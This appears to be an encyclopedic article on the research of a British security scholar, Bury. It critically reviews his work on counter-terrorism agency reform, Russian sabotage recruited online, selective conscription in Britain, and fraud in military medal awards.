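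In June 2025 Bury led the annual conference of the European Expert Network on Terrorism Issues, which brought more than 60 academics and practitioners to Bath. The German federal police paid part of the cost. Commander Dominic Murphy, head of the Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command, gave the keynote, and Bury presented some of his fellowship research. These contacts matter to his work because much of his evidence on counter-terrorism comes from officials who agree to talk to him. He also works on an intelligence reform project at the think-tank GLOBSEC and belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded to keep terrorists off their platforms.

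### How counter-terrorism agencies changed

In *Post-Fordism and the Transformation of Transatlantic Counter-Terrorism*, which appeared in print in 2024, Bury (2022) argued that the CIA and the FBI had changed a great deal, and that agencies in other Western countries had changed in much the same way. In 2005 the political scientist Amy Zegart had doubted that the CIA and the FBI would change much, and had blamed the attacks of 11 September 2001 mainly on their failure to adapt after the Cold War.

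He explained the pattern with post-Fordism, the theory he had already applied to the Army Reserve. On this account, headquarters tightened their control of management but left more decisions to people in the field. The main intelligence services worked more closely with bodies that had a peripheral role in counter-terrorism, such as local police and finance ministries. Information moved through networks instead of up and down hierarchies, and private companies took on more of the work.

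Bury interviewed 24 current and former officials between 2016 and 2021, including former directors of the CIA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ. The best material concerns fusion centres, where staff from several agencies sit together, each with access to their own agency's databases. The Americans opened one in May 2003 with about three dozen people. John Brennan, who ran it and later led the CIA, started with half a dozen computer servers under his desk.

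Britain followed in June. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, cleared a floor of its headquarters, and each agency brought its own computers. When a name came up, an officer could walk round the desks and find out what every service had on that person. After the Madrid bombings of 2004, the Dutch set up a stricter version in which agencies pool what they know but nobody may take the information outside. MI5 also opened regional offices from 2004, partly because its London teams spent so much time driving on motorways.

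These examples show that the agencies changed and ended up looking alike, but they are weaker evidence of why. David Omand, who helped set up the British centre, told Bury that he and Brennan had visited each other to compare notes, so governments may simply have copied one another. Bury has better evidence of business influence at the NSA. Its director, Michael Hayden, hired a finance chief from an investment firm and found an inspector general through an advertisement in the Wall Street Journal.

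Outsourcing fits the theory less well. Contractors made up 28 per cent of the American intelligence workforce in 2010, but Bury accepts that nobody planned this. A former personnel chief said it had happened "by default", because the agencies had no other choice.

He also put the theory to his interviewees and reported that they broadly agreed. Hayden replied that it was "exactly what we did". But many of them had led the reforms, so they had reason to like a theory that describes them as successful modernisers. One of them, the former US homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff, had already published with Bury on counter-terrorism. Bury recognised the risk of bias and checked the interviews against other sources, though these included memoirs by some of the same officials.

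His claim that the new organisation works better is weaker. British agencies stopped 27 late-stage plots between March 2017 and October 2020, and American special forces in Iraq went from 18 raids a month in 2004 to 300 in 2006. But Britain had more than tripled its spending on the intelligence services by 2019, and MI5 had roughly doubled in size. Bury acknowledges that money and new laws helped, but he cannot separate their effect from that of better organisation. The number of raids also measures effort more than success, and the group the Americans were raiding, al-Qaeda in Iraq, later became Islamic State.

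### Saboteurs for hire

Bury next borrowed another idea from the world of work, the gig economy, in which people take short jobs through online platforms. *Russian Sabotage in the Gig Economy Era* (2024) uses it to explain a wave of sabotage in countries that support Ukraine. Bury was the fourth author, after Daniela Richterova, Elena Grossfeld and Magda Long.

*A New Era of Russian Sabotage*, published by KCSI, an intelligence research centre at King's College London, summarises the argument. During the Cold War, Soviet bloc officers chose their saboteurs in person, then trained and supervised them. Czech archives contain plans for a dozen attacks by such agents. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments expelled large numbers of Russian intelligence officers, and Moscow turned to recruiting strangers online. Encrypted messages, digital maps and cryptocurrency let its officers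 direct and pay people they never meet. This lowers training costs and lets Russia attempt more attacks at once while denying that it ordered them.

Bury and his co-authors called the recent wave of attacks arguably the most severe that the West had faced since the Second World War. They also said they had no evidence that Moscow had carried out sabotage during the Cold War, so they were comparing recent attacks with old plans. In 2024, Russia was still only suspected of being responsible for several of the incidents on their list, including a fire at a London aid warehouse and an explosion at a Welsh arms factory.

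Later research partly supports this argument. Schuurman (2025), in *Russia's disposable agents*, studied the people who carried out such operations in Europe between 2022 and 2025. Their networks appeared hierarchical, with members kept apart from one another, and Russian officers' careless security may have made the attacks harder to deny. So the people at the bottom may be casual labour, but the organisation above them looks more traditional than the comparison with freelancing suggests. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which grew out of a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw, uses the gig-economy label more narrowly, for attacks by civilian recruits on mostly civilian targets.

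### The case for selective conscription

Post-Fordist armies are small by design, but Bury (2024) argued in *The End of the All-Volunteer Force* that Britain's had become too small. The article went online in December 2024 and appeared in the RUSI Journal in February 2025. In its subtitle, adapted from the film *Dr Strangelove*, Bury says he has learned to love selective conscription.

Bury argues that social, cultural and economic changes have left young people with less understanding of the armed forces, less sympathy for them and less desire to join. The forces also struggle to keep the people they have. According to Bury's article, they lost experienced personnel almost 60 per cent faster than they recruited replacements in 2023. All three services, especially the army, therefore lack mass (the numbers they would need to keep fighting after heavy losses) while the threats to Britain are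 growing.

Drawing on the best practice of other countries, Bury proposes keeping professional forces while also conscripting a small number of highly selected people into the regulars and reserves. He expects this to improve young people's understanding of the military and make society more resilient. It would also create the records and systems for conscripting many more people quickly in an emergency. This last benefit would be the hardest to get by other means, since a country that has not conscripted anyone for sixty years can't easily start during a war.

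Elisabeth Braw, who gave evidence to MPs alongside Bury in 2021, had already recommended learning from Norway. The Norwegian forces test all 18-year-olds but take only about 17 per cent, which makes selection an honour, and around a quarter of the conscripts become professional soldiers. Britain would have to be much more selective, because roughly 750,000 people in the country turn 18 each year and 17 per cent of them would outnumber the entire regular army. A scheme that took 10,000 a year would select about one in 75. That might suit the army, but it would give very few families direct experience of military life, making it harder to close the gap between soldiers and society as Bury hopes.

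The main objection is that Britain can find enough soldiers without conscription. RUSI's *Conscription in the UK*, published before Bury's article, called national service "a solution in search of a problem". It was responding to commentators who had interpreted a speech by the head of the army, General Sir Patrick Sanders, as a call for conscription. Sanders had said Britain needed a credible army of 120,000, including reserves. The army had about 100,000 regulars and reservists on paper, and around 9,000 soldiers were leaving each year, many of whom could be recalled for five or six years. Recalling fewer than half of those who left over five years would fill the gap of about 20,000.

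Recalling former soldiers is a good answer to a shortage of 20,000 if they turn up. Bury had suggested in 2021 that the army call some of them up to test whether they would. But recall does less about the problem he starts from, which is that the army loses people faster than it replaces them. If that continues, there will eventually be fewer former soldiers to recall.

Critics also doubt the European comparison. In The Independent's *Why Gen-Zers like me would think twice about fighting for our country*, an analyst named Mundell pointed out that countries with conscription often border Russia and fear invasion by land. He thought Britain might do better to spend its money on submarine hunting, air power and nuclear deterrence. His argument about borders applies better to Norway than to Denmark or Sweden, which have no land border with Russia.

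Selection also has a financial cost for those selected. A Danish study of a draft lottery, summarised in Economics Observatory's *What do we know about the effects of military conscription*, found that able men, the very people a selective scheme would want, lost an estimated $23,000 in lifetime earnings.

Bury had aimed his proposal at the government's coming defence review. The review, published in June 2025, instead proposed military gap years for school leavers, according to Tusa's *How Gen Z could be nudged into conscription* (2025). Ed Arnold of RUSI told BBC News that attempts to start a national conversation about service had "pretty much backfired" (*How long Britain could really fight for if war broke out tomorrow*, 2025).

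### Medals and fraud

Bury has also studied how armies award medals for bravery, working with Anthony King, his former supervisor. *How (Not) to Win a Medal* (King and Bury, 2023) starts with fraud, because a false award exposes how the system reaches its decisions. A committee of six senior officers decides most British gallantry medals without having seen any of the acts. They read a citation, a short report normally written by the officer who commanded the action, and score it out of ten. A citation that averages six or more has a very good chance of success. One of the eight officers interviewed, all of whom had experience of the process, repeated a saying from inside it, "It's not how you fight, it's how you write."

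The only proven British medal fraud in twenty years came from the 2008 tour of Bury's battalion. Major Robert Armstrong, an artillery officer attached to it, received the Military Cross for rallying Afghan troops during a Taliban ambush. Two corporals who were there later said there was no enemy fire when a vehicle hit an IED. An investigation found outright falsehoods in his claims, and he lost the medal.

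The battalion had taken unusual care over its citations. In 2006 one of its companies had fought beside the Parachute Regiment and suffered 17 per cent casualties, but had received a single Mention in Despatches while the paratroopers won many awards. So for 2008, battalion headquarters set up a small board to check citations and improve the writing, a skill it had learned from the paratroopers. The board could not properly check this citation because Armstrong had commanded the action himself and few other officers had been near enough to see it. The rules also required the board to keep citations confidential.

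King and Bury concluded that professional procedures had made a new kind of fraud possible, because a committee that relies on good paperwork is vulnerable to a skilled and cynical writer. That is plausible, but one proven case among 359 medals is not enough to tell whether fraud has become easier. By their own account, a British general in the 1850s could get his son an undeserved Victoria Cross. Bury also had a connection to the case, because the finding that the battalion had acted honestly concerned his own former unit. He had reason to welcome it, although he had served with Ranger Company in Sangin and not at headquarters.

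In the paper, King and Bury also argue that medals now reward professional skill more than status, and have become slightly easier to win. All four Victoria Crosses from Iraq and Afghanistan went to corporals or privates. In the Second World War, the army gave one Military Cross or Military Medal for every 22 soldiers killed or wounded, compared with one for every 8 in Iraq and one for every 20 in Afghanistan. Most of the increase therefore comes from Iraq, where King and Bury had to estimate some of the wounded. The army gave the next medal up less often in Afghanistan than in the Second World War, with one for every 110 casualties compared with one for every 86, though the Second World War figure also includes a leadership award.

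In *Above and Beyond the Call of Duty*, King and Bury (2025) extended the argument to the US Army's Medal of Honor. They compared this century's awards with those of the Second World War and argued that heroism has become professional, in line with how an army of volunteers sees itself. Some scholars hold instead that the medal now mainly rewards saving lives, while others think it still honours traditional courage in battle.

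### Technology and press commentary

Drones are a small part of the medals research. In 2023 King and Bury rejected the conclusion that armies no longer reward traditional bravery, after setting out the view that remote weapons leave less room for courage on the battlefield. They also remarked that it would be difficult to decorate a drone pilot thousands of miles from the front. Bury wrote in 2022 that any revolution AI brought to intelligence work would probably depend at least partly on the kinds of organisation he had described. According to the University of Bath, his fellowship also covers how AI and large datasets affect cooperation between agencies. These statements concern intelligence and military culture more than fighting on land. His Bath profile lists warfare, military organisation and the effect of information technology on terrorism among his interests, but not AI.

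Bury often comments on Ukraine, Taiwan and terrorism for broadcasters including the BBC, Sky News and Al Jazeera, and he has appeared in every series of National Geographic's *Nazi Megastructures*. On 14 August 2024, eight days after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, he published a commentary with a headline describing Vladimir Putin as on the back foot "for now". The caution was justified, since Russia had retaken nearly all of the ground by the following spring. In November 2024, The Telegraph's *The map that shows Russia's 'secret war' with the West has now begun* brought the gig-economy argument to a wider audience but credited it to academics at RUSI, which had only published the article.
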